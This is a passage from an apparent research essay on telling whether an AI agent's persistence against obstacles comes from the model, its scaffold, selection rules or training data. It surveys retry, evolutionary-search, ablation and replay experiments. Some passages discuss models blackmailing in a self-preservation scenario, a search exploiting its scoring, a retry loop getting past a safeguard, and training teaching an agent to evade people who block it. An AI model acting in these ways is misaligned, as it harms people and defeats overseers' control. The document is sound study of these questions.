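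### Attempts that succeed and fail together

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model always uses A on 60% of tasks, always B on 30% and always C on 10%. Its average choices are the same as before, but repeating an attempt never changes the method. After someone blocks A, five attempts succeed on only 40% of tasks, not 92%. An experimenter who assumed that uninformed attempts leave A 40% of the time would also misjudge the effect of feedback. If informed attempts left A 30% of the time, the experimenter would think this was below chance, although the true uninformed rate is zero. Experimenters therefore have to measure the uninformed rate by repeating attempts on the same tasks.

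Real tasks lie between these extremes. If every task had a 15.9% success rate, five attempts would solve 58% of them, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% in Brown and colleagues' experiment. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar example from another coding agent, USEagent, which solved 33.2% of tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five fresh ones. If every task had a 33.2% success rate, five attempts would solve 86.7%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the shortfall. The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly because the hardest ones are almost never solved.

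Different models can even fail at the same point in a task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. There were 19 chains that no model completed in any of its eight attempts.

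Attempts can also depend on each other when they share a context window, because a failed attempt that stays there can affect the next one. Yang models this by giving every attempt after a failure a lower chance of success. For an agent that solved 76.1% of tasks with one attempt and 81.2% with three, he calculates that the later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. The model fits almost perfectly because he chose its one free parameter to match a single result. The same figures would also be explained if the tasks left after the first attempt were harder.

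### When a failed attempt encourages repetition

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of context directly. He gave six very small language models (at most 1.7 billion weights) a simulated office with tools for tasks such as finding a contact. He then inserted the same faulty tool call into each model's context, followed by an error message, a success message, or a neutral acknowledgement.

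Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the attempt and its error message. The increase was nearly as large with the neutral message, so most of it came from the models copying the call from their context. In a second test, on repairing short programs, real error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but copying had a much stronger effect.

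D therefore needs a careful control. Suppose seeing an earlier attempt with A raises the chance of another A from 0.6 to 0.9, and a failure notice brings it back down to 0.6. A model that sees the notice then chooses something other than A 40% of the time, while a model that sees the same attempt with a neutral message does so only 10% of the time, so the notice has a large effect. Comparing only with a model that starts afresh would hide this effect, because that model also chooses something other than A 40% of the time. Experimenters need both comparisons, because the fresh start shows whether the feedback loop beats fresh samples and the neutral message shows whether the model responds to failure.

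The choice of control matters even more with greedy decoding. Gumaan used it to run Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, letting the model work freely. When the scaffold deleted each failed call, which restored the context that had produced it, 80% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures, compared with 31% when the calls stayed in view. With greedy decoding, almost any added text may change the answer, so a change after an error message doesn't show that the content of the message mattered.

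In another version, the sampling software prevented the model from writing the exact text of a call that had already failed. Repeats fell to 8%, and the model produced different calls instead. In the log, the model would appear to abandon failed methods, but the software forced the changes. The model solved 42% of tasks with or without this restriction.

### Does failure feedback beat fresh samples?

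Many studies can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, because they compare repeated attempts with a single one. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and details of failed tests on 32 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found large gains over one attempt. Some of those gains would probably have appeared if the models had simply tried again without feedback.

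*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) included the missing control. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short programs for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries after an initial failure. Some retries started afresh from the original prompt. Others showed the model its failed program, with either a bare notice that it was wrong or the test output. In the last version, the model also had to explain the failure before trying again. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

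| Retry method | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output and explanation | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to add 12.2 points to the smallest model's initial success rate, but the result is still 6.1 points below that of fresh samples. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh samples. So these models changed their method less after learning that it had failed, although this experiment can't separate the effect of being told of the failure from that of seeing the old program.

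More capable models give a more mixed picture. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared five independent attempts with five attempts in sequence, where the model saw its earlier answers and some form of feedback. In one set of tasks, a grader checked each answer against a detailed list of requirements. The researchers counted how many of the requirements that the first answer missed were met by the best later answer:

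| What the model saw before trying again | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the list | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the list | 73.8% |

The first row shows how selection alone can look like repair. The models had no sign that an earlier answer had failed, but their fresh answers "repaired" more than a third of the failures because the researchers kept the best of several draws. The second row isn't strong evidence that the models were indifferent to failure, because some of the requirements were hard to guess. In one task, a strength coach for women had to turn away a user and give the user's gender as the reason, and an answer that gave another reason failed. Even a person who badly wanted to pass might not have worked that out from a failure notice with no explanation.

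In programming, where a model can look for its own mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more tasks when it saw its earlier code and a notice that it had failed, with no details, than it did with independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points. Qwen also resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet never did. Independent sampling can't explain Sonnet's gain, so it is the best evidence here of a model doing more than sampling again, though rereading its code might have helped even without the notice.

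A model may change the content of its answers in ways that have nothing to do with the obstacle. Yen and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and had to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The model answered and was told it should have declined. It then recommended live event painting, then pet portraits, then painting commissions, each time answering the question instead of declining it. Someone who counted new suggestions would conclude that the model was trying one approach after another. Experimenters therefore have to decide in advance which changes would count as a way around the obstacle.

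### Evolutionary search against plain sampling

Selection can also happen repeatedly. In *evolutionary code search*, a language model writes programs, another program scores them, and some of the better ones go back into the prompt as material for the next generation. The record shows abandoned approaches and gradual improvements, as an inventor's notebook would. The final result is still poor evidence that the search learned from its failures if independent samples do as well with the same budget.

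*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this comparison using two simple methods. The first samples programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in generations and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. The paper compares these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a general evolutionary system, and AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions. The last two columns count the problems on which each simple method did at least as well as the system it was compared with.

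| Problems | Budget for each | Opponent | Independent samples | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Independent samples were clearly worse in the competitions, so seeing earlier programs seems to help there. In the other two domains, the more elaborate methods added little, and people's choices about the prompt and the problem's formulation mattered more. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. When the researchers rewrote another problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods beat the previous record.

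In a fourth domain, the methods designed scaffolds for answering competition maths questions. The selected scaffolds lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new questions. This was partly because the new questions were probably harder, but also because the original scores were noisy and the selected scaffolds had scored well partly by chance. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling performed about equally well. In the original test, asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer had beaten both.

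The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, and such results can depend heavily on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. On one task, a strategy went from worst with a single starting point to best with forty. Evolution clearly helps in some cases, though. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs to manage a mobile network, with 64 proposals per run. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving.

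### The selection rule holds the end

A system that only samples and selects can still be pursuing something. Natural selection gets past obstacles very effectively, even though the variation it works on arises regardless of whether it will be useful. A forum comment, *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”*, gives the example of a virus that keeps mutating while people try to wipe it out. In a straightforward sense, evolution steers towards a world in which the virus survives. Sampling can be just as effective against a safeguard. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past it, a loop that makes 100 independent attempts and keeps any success will get past it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

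In another chapter of the *Principles*, James described the pursuit of ends in similar terms. He compared the activity of a complex brain to "dice thrown forever on a table" and asked what chance there was of high numbers coming up unless something loaded the dice. He answered that consciousness loads them, and called it a selecting agency with interests of its own. But loading a die makes the next throw more likely to be a six, while throwing a fair die and keeping only the sixes leaves that chance unchanged. Comparing informed and uninformed attempts tests for loading.

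In best-of-n selection, the goal is in the selection rule. You can check this by changing the rule without changing the model. If the rule keeps any program that passes the tests, the system gets round the block on A by using B or C. If the rule keeps only programs that use A, the same model with the same probabilities appears to persist with a method that doesn't work. As with a loop that resubmits a prompt until the tests pass, treating the success as a sign of goal-directedness gives a true positive for the whole system but a false positive for the model.

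A poor selection rule misdirects the system just as a poor check misdirects a retry loop. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) re-ran the programs that evolutionary searches had produced, and a fivefold improvement on one task disappeared. The search had favoured a program that exploited the scoring, which could happen without the model wishing to cheat.

How far the pursuit of a goal extends depends on where the selection rule is applied. The essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes a selection process, which can try many options and output only the best, from a controller such as a guided missile, which has only one path, so every move counts. A coding agent in a sandbox can discard failed attempts, but an agent can't take back emails it has sent. With only one attempt, the model in the example gets around the block 40% of the time instead of 92%. If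 the selector is a person who reads a thousand transcripts and publishes the most striking one, no part of the deployed system has the goal.

Training can build the rule's effects into the model. Suppose developers collect the attempts that succeeded after a failure notice and train the model to make such attempts more likely. The model may then leave A more often after a notice that A has failed, which would raise D above zero. The change of method would then no longer depend on anyone selecting the results. But it could still be a learned response to failure notices rather than the pursuit of a goal, as with the robots' recoveries.

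## Experiments that separate the model, the scaffold and the training data

Developers can move persistence from a loop into a model's weights, and the system may still behave the same way. To find out which part is responsible, researchers have to change one part and hold the others fixed. With two parts, the simplest method is to test every combination.

### Two models, with and without a loop

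Suppose an experimenter blocks an agent's usual method and counts the runs in which it is still working on the task an hour later. She tests a weak and a strong model, each with and without a loop that restarts it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | No loop | Loop | Effect of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 60% | +50 |
| Strong model | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| Effect of the better model | +40 | +30 | |

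On average, the strong model adds (40 + 30) / 2 = 35 points and the loop adds (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 points. The loop adds 40 points to the strong model and 50 to the weak one, so the *interaction* is 40 − 50 = −10 points.

The model's share of the improvement from 10% to 90% depends on the order in which the experimenter makes the changes. If she upgrades the model first, that adds 40 points and the loop then adds another 40. If she adds the loop first, it adds 50 points and the model upgrade then adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives 35 points for the model and 45 for the loop. This is a reasonable convention, but the results give no reason to prefer it to either order.

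Even the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. The loop adds more percentage points to the weak model, but it prevents a larger share of the strong model's failures. The weak model gives up in 90% of runs without the loop and 40% with it, a 56% reduction, compared with 80% for the strong model.

Studies with many models and scaffolds usually report shares of variance. In the example, the scores differ from their overall average of 52.5% by 17.5 points because of the model, 22.5 because of the loop and 2.5 because of the interaction. Squaring these numbers and dividing each square by their total gives shares of 37%, 62% and 1%. These shares depend on which models are compared. If a model that scores 45% without the loop and 86% with it replaces the weak model, the model's share falls to about 1% because the two models now hardly differ, although the strong model and the loop are unchanged.

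A variance share describes differences among the systems compared. If every system used the same loop, the loop's share would be zero, even if no model would have kept working for ten minutes without it.

### What coding leaderboards can separate

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, calculated such shares from public results on two coding benchmarks. The analysis treats an agent's ability as a sum,

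ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect,

where the pair effect covers whatever the other two leave unexplained. An agent's log-odds of solving a task are its ability minus the task's difficulty.

| Runs compared | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 SWE-bench Verified runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 of these where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| All 143 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

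The first row is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company tests its model only in its own scaffold and scores well, the results can't show how much each contributed. The statistical method still estimates their separate contributions, but those estimates depend mostly on its assumptions about how effects are distributed. For the second row, Bulut removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had at least two models.

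This left only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, so the shares are imprecise. The interval for the model's share is 54% to 93%, and the interval for the scaffold's share is 2% to 39%, which just includes the original 38%. Terminal-Bench has many more models that appear in several scaffolds, and its intervals are much narrower: 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold.

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of the model and the scaffold add up. One team that Bulut discusses found that they do, but another found that the better scaffold for one model can be the worse one for another. Six of that team's nine tests for an interaction were statistically significant. In Bulut's data, an agent from the company EPAM solved 53% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result for that model. With GPT-4o, the same agent solved 26%, while two other scaffolds solved 38% to 39%.

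Bulut rejects strict additivity of model and scaffold effects on both benchmarks but finds the departure small. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two effects predicted success rates to within 7.4 points on average for pairs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs but never together. The pair effect also includes luck and unlabelled differences such as scaffold versions, so not all of it is interaction.

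None of these effects is causal, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. A company with a strong model may also have more engineers to work on its scaffold. The "model" share combines size, training method and training data, since two models usually differ in all three.

More importantly, these are shares of differences in task success, so a figure of 81% doesn't mean that the model supplies 81% of an agent's persistence, or that 81% of its goal is in the weights. Success and persistence can differ widely. In AutoLab's long research tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 improved its scores quickly but almost always stopped early.

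### Every model in every scaffold

Running every model in every scaffold avoids confounding the effects of the two. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 simulated medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in success, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and variation between repeated runs for 18%. The shares depended on the task, and when the agent had to find a fact in a long patient history, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%.

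Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in one scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in that scaffold (45.9%). They say a crossed experiment could refute their claim if it showed more variance between models than between scaffolds.

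Wang and colleagues found this for all four kinds of task, but their five models were smaller open-weight ones of varying ability, so the result doesn't settle the claim about leading models. When they looked at only three of the five, the scaffold mattered more on the patient histories. Much of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of models, as in the invented example where the model's share fell from 37% to 1%.

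Testing on more tasks can't make up for having too few scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability is still only

M / (M + I/s),

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, two scaffolds give a reliability of at most 0.67, and ten give 0.91. Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them. Anyone who wants to credit a model with persistence should therefore test it in several scaffolds.

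### Removing one component

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't identify which part matters, so Wang and colleagues built one with parts they could switch off separately. One part had the model write a plan and showed it the plan at every turn. Without this part, GPT-OSS-120B's median run on browser tasks fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 percentage points, to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on the same tasks didn't clearly change. Much of GPT-OSS-120B's persistence evidently depended on the planning component, which another model may not need.

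Shorter runs don't always mean less persistence. Runs also became shorter when the researchers switched off the summaries of older text. In 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, the record outgrew the space allowed, which ended the run whether or not the model would have continued.

It is also unclear what the planning component contributed, because switching it off removed the planning tool, its instructions, the reminders and the displayed plan together. The model may have used the plan's content, or it may have kept going because displayed text mentioned unfinished work. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removes a similar set of components together.

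A sham plan can help separate the effect of a plan's content from the effect of its length. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a prewritten plan for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the company's policies. The real plans raised success by 7.17 points more than the sham ones (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), so their content probably mattered. But the real plans also contained information about how to do the task, which may have helped the agents succeed more often without making them any more persistent.

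Some components are hard to remove completely. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid an agent's memory of the current run from the model, but the scaffold's own checks still used it. They left the agent's operating rules in place because removing them would have disrupted normal operation. With the memory hidden, the number of tasks in which the agent looked up known information at least three times rose from 14 to 48. Someone counting attempts could mistake these repeats for persistence.

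Ablation is least informative when one model call does several jobs. After an error, an agent may use a single call to detect the failure, diagnose its cause, choose another method and decide whether to continue. Removing the call removes all four abilities, so if the agent then fails the task, the experimenter can't tell which of them it needed.

A researcher can sometimes keep a model call and overwrite part of its output. In Claude Code's goal mode, for example, she could keep the second model's verdict of "not yet met" and replace its reason with a neutral sentence. This works only if the output gives the result of each job separately. If the network detects the failure and selects the next method in the same computation, editing its text can't separate the two. Jung and Son's Battleship layers were easier to separate because most of them were ordinary code.

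Removing one component at a time can hide its effect if another component produces the same behavior. Suppose a prompt tells an agent never to stop before the tests pass, and a loop also restarts it whenever it stops. The agent persists in 90% of runs with either or both, and in 10% with neither. Removing only one changes nothing, so two separate ablations would suggest that neither matters. Testing all four combinations shows that removing both lowers persistence by 80 percentage points. With ten components there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so experimenters have to choose which components to test together.

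### Replaying a run from the obstacle

In an ablation, two complete runs may reach the obstacle in different states, or one may never reach it. *Counterfactual replay* avoids this by starting every comparison from the same recorded moment. For a varying-means test, it could go as follows:

1. Record a run, including the prompts, outputs, tool results, notes, files and sampling settings. Choose the moment just after news of the block arrives and before the model responds.
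2. Restore the system and its environment to that moment, and check that they match the record.
3. Continue the run many times with nothing changed. These continuations are the control.
4. Change one thing (the model, the instruction, the notes or the retry rule) and continue the same number of times.
5. Sort the continuations by rules written in advance. The system may find a new route to the same end, repeat the blocked method, pursue a different end or stop.
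6. Compare each changed version with the control, and repeat the procedure on many recorded runs.

In an invented example, the unchanged system finds a new route to its end in 80% of continuations. The figure is 75% with a different model, 78% without the notes, and 30% with the retry rule switched off. When the experimenter replaces the instruction, the system still heads for the old end in 5% of continuations and finds a route to the new one in 77%. These results would suggest that the instruction supplies the end and the retry rule supplies much of the persistence. They wouldn't show that the model is unimportant, since both models may be good at finding routes.

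The number of continuations matters a lot. If the true rates are 40% and 60%, the difference measured from five continuations of each kind has a standard error of 31 points, which is larger than the true difference of 20 points. With a hundred of each, the standard error is 7 points.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this kind of replay to test whether language models could repair another agent's failure by replacing one action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where a program could repeat all the earlier actions and check that every result matched the record exactly. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement action. The score was

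success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the agent's own action.

The second term is a placebo control. It removes the successes the agent would have had anyway, through luck or because of the restart. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself, and replacement actions from the best model raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The experiment changed only actions, but the same control would work for changes to the notes or the retry rule.

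Restarting the whole task is a poor substitute for replay. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of language-model agents three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, even though the temperature was zero. A researcher who had changed the instructions before one of the failed repeats could easily have blamed the change for the failure.

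Luan and colleagues replayed the records of failed runs up to the failure. This reproduced the failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they reran the task from the start. In most cases they could reuse only two or three recorded steps, and replaying helped more when they could reuse more. In one replay, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error that it hadn't returned in the original run, so a complete restoration also has to cover outside conditions, such as how websites respond.

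It is often impossible to repeat an agent's run exactly while changing only one thing. *RippleCP* (2026) restores an agent's files and transcript, but not its running processes, and cannot control the random numbers used in sampling. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes recording those numbers and reusing them with an edited prompt, so that any difference in the output comes from the edit. This requires control of the sampling software, which users of commercial models often lack.

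Two continuations can also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes removing the option that a web agent had chosen and running the agent again. By the next step, the original and changed runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and they had often reached quite different pages. The first decision after a change is the most direct evidence of how the model responds to it, because later decisions also depend on where the first one led.

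The message that reports the obstacle should stay the same in every version. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compares a scaffold that runs a command and shows the error with one that blocks the command and reports the block. It found that such differences change a model's predictions about what happens next and the actions it recommends. The study mostly measured forecasts rather than completed actions, but the finding is a good reason not to swap the whole scaffold when testing a retry rule.

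### Histories that the model would not have written

Replay can also mislead when an experimenter edits the record. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using Anthropic's blackmail scenario. They took written reasoning by four open-weight models that ended in blackmail. For each sentence, they had the model regenerate that sentence and everything after it 100 times.

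An idea often returned a few sentences after the researchers removed it, so they kept resampling until it stayed away and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts, fewer than any other type of sentence, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The KL divergence between the outcome distributions with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to an average change of at most about four percentage points in the probability of any outcome. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

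This is further evidence that a phrase like "self-preservation is critical" in a model's reasoning reveals little about why the model acts. It is weaker evidence about whether the threat of replacement matters, because the threat was still in the emails and a model could respond to it without writing about survival. Similarly, Macar and colleagues call their result suggestive because a model's internal processing may not match what it writes.

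They also tested whether adding a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt, changed the final decision. Sentences that people had written, or that came from other runs, had little effect. The models often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Sentences with the intended meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An experimenter who tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubt makes no difference.

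Two of the changes an experimenter can make in a replay may leave a model working from text it would not have written. If she rewrites an agent's notes, the agent may ignore them for that reason. If she swaps the model, the new one continues from a history that another model produced. To check whether this affects the result, she can also give each model the other's history, as Arike and colleagues did.

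The researcher can resample the model's notes until one has the content she wants. But this can introduce another bias, because a model that writes "this approach is hopeless" may have done so in response to something else that also affects what it does next. The method also fails if the model never writes such a note.

Deleting an instruction doesn't remove its effect on what the model has already written. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the beginning of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An agent that keeps working towards an instructed outcome after someone deletes the instruction may likewise be following its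 earlier reasoning.

### Changing what the model learned

Replay can't remove the effects of training from the weights. The most direct way to test the effect of training data is to train two copies of a network, one with a certain class of examples and one without. The second copy should get other examples of similar length and difficulty instead, so that both get the same amount of training. The experimenter then tests both copies with and without the obstacle.

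| Training data | Success without the obstacle | Success with the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Includes detours round locked doors | 95% | 80% |
| Other examples instead | 94% | 30% |

In this invented case, the detour examples add 50 points when there is an obstacle and only 1 when there isn't, so they help specifically with rerouting. If the scores in both columns had fallen by 50 points, the second copy would have been worse at the task in general. The experimenter should train several copies of each kind, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ.

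Tice and colleagues used this kind of retraining to study how text about AI affects a model's choices, and Ge and colleagues used it to study robots' recoveries. Retraining the largest language models this way is usually too expensive. Smaller models are cheaper to retrain, but they may behave differently.

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of an example without retraining. The method calculates how the weights would shift if one example counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change a chosen behaviour. Let g_z be the gradient of the error on example z, meaning the rate at which that error changes with each weight. Let g_f be the gradient of a score for the behaviour, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Removing z from n examples then changes the score by about

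(1/n) g_fᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The error on each number is half its squared distance from the weight, so training sets the weight to the numbers' average, 5. For the number 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the weight by −4/3. The weight actually falls to 3, the average of 2 and 4, a change of −2. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the formula would be almost exact.

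The formula is much less accurate for removing many examples at once, which is the case that matters for coverage. If a thousand examples all produce the same detour, removing any one changes very little because the other 999 remain. Removing them all might eliminate the detour, but the thousand tiny estimates may add up to much less than that. The same problem arose with the instruction and the loop, where there was only one backup. In large networks, researchers also have to approximate H, and training usually stops before it reaches the minimum that the formula assumes.

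Influence estimates are therefore most useful for deciding what to test by retraining. For the blackmail threats, the estimates might rank stories about AI or stories about desperate employees highest. Researchers could then train smaller models, leaving out one group at a time, and see which omission reduces the threats.

Researchers could also leave one kind of obstacle out of the training data at a time. Suppose a network trained with locked doors reroutes around them in 80% of runs. If it still does so in 75% of runs when trained without them, those examples made little difference. If the rate drops to 20%, the original training probably taught it a response specific to locked doors.

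The held-out obstacles have to differ in kind from those used in training. Canale and Soulis can generate any number of new tasks, but they note that a model could still learn the structure of their generator. Similarly, moving a locked door to a new position doesn't make it a new kind of obstacle. Language models are especially difficult to test this way, because a model may have read about locked doors in pretraining even if its developers left them out of all later training.

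A general habit of trying something else after a failure could pass this test too, so the experimenter also has to change the end.

### When only retraining makes a system adapt

A system sometimes gets round an obstacle only after its developers have retrained it, which raises the question of whether the trained system is the one that adapted. Kenton and colleagues address this by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise its profit counts as an agent because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe completely doesn't count, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

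To turn this into experiments, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism*, which specifies how it depends on the others. For the mouse on the ice, the slipperiness is the mechanism that links the mouse's choice to its position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy changes.

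The experimenter can then separate ends from means by cutting causal links. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes, a mouse that is after cheese should stop adapting to the slipperiness, which shows that its position was only a means. If the mouse's choices no longer affect anything, the mouse should stop adapting altogether.

The timing of a change also matters. If a mouse learns only between trials, it can't adapt to a change in the ice during a trial. But if the change lasts for many trials, it can. An experimenter can therefore introduce the same change in three ways and see when the system first adapts:

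- She describes the change in the context window during a run. If the system adapts at once, the model and its context are enough.
- She lets the scaffold record the results in notes for later runs. If the system adapts only then, the adaptation depends on the scaffold's memory.
- She retrains the network under the new conditions. If nothing else works, the adaptation belongs to the network together with its training process.

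The taxi networks fit the last case, because researchers had to train on different routes to get a network that often coped with many detours. The system that adapts here includes the training process and the researchers who chose the routes.

The definition doesn't determine where to draw the boundary of a system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents and a simpler diagram contains only one, though both are accurate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in a diagram that includes mechanisms but none in essentially the same model without them. It also argues that a measure of degree would be more suitable than the method's yes-or-no answer.

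Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce false positives unless strong assumptions hold. One assumption is that every agent makes the best available choice after each change, which trained networks often fail to do. A network may adapt too little for the experimenter to notice, so a negative result is also weak evidence.

Including the training process matters most for predicting future versions of a system. Suppose an agent stops whenever a person blocks its work, and its developers train the next version on the same tasks with a reward for finishing them. If some training runs include such blocks, the new version may learn to get around them. This adaptation can happen through training alone, without either version adapting while it runs, and the goal persists in the reward that the developers keep using.
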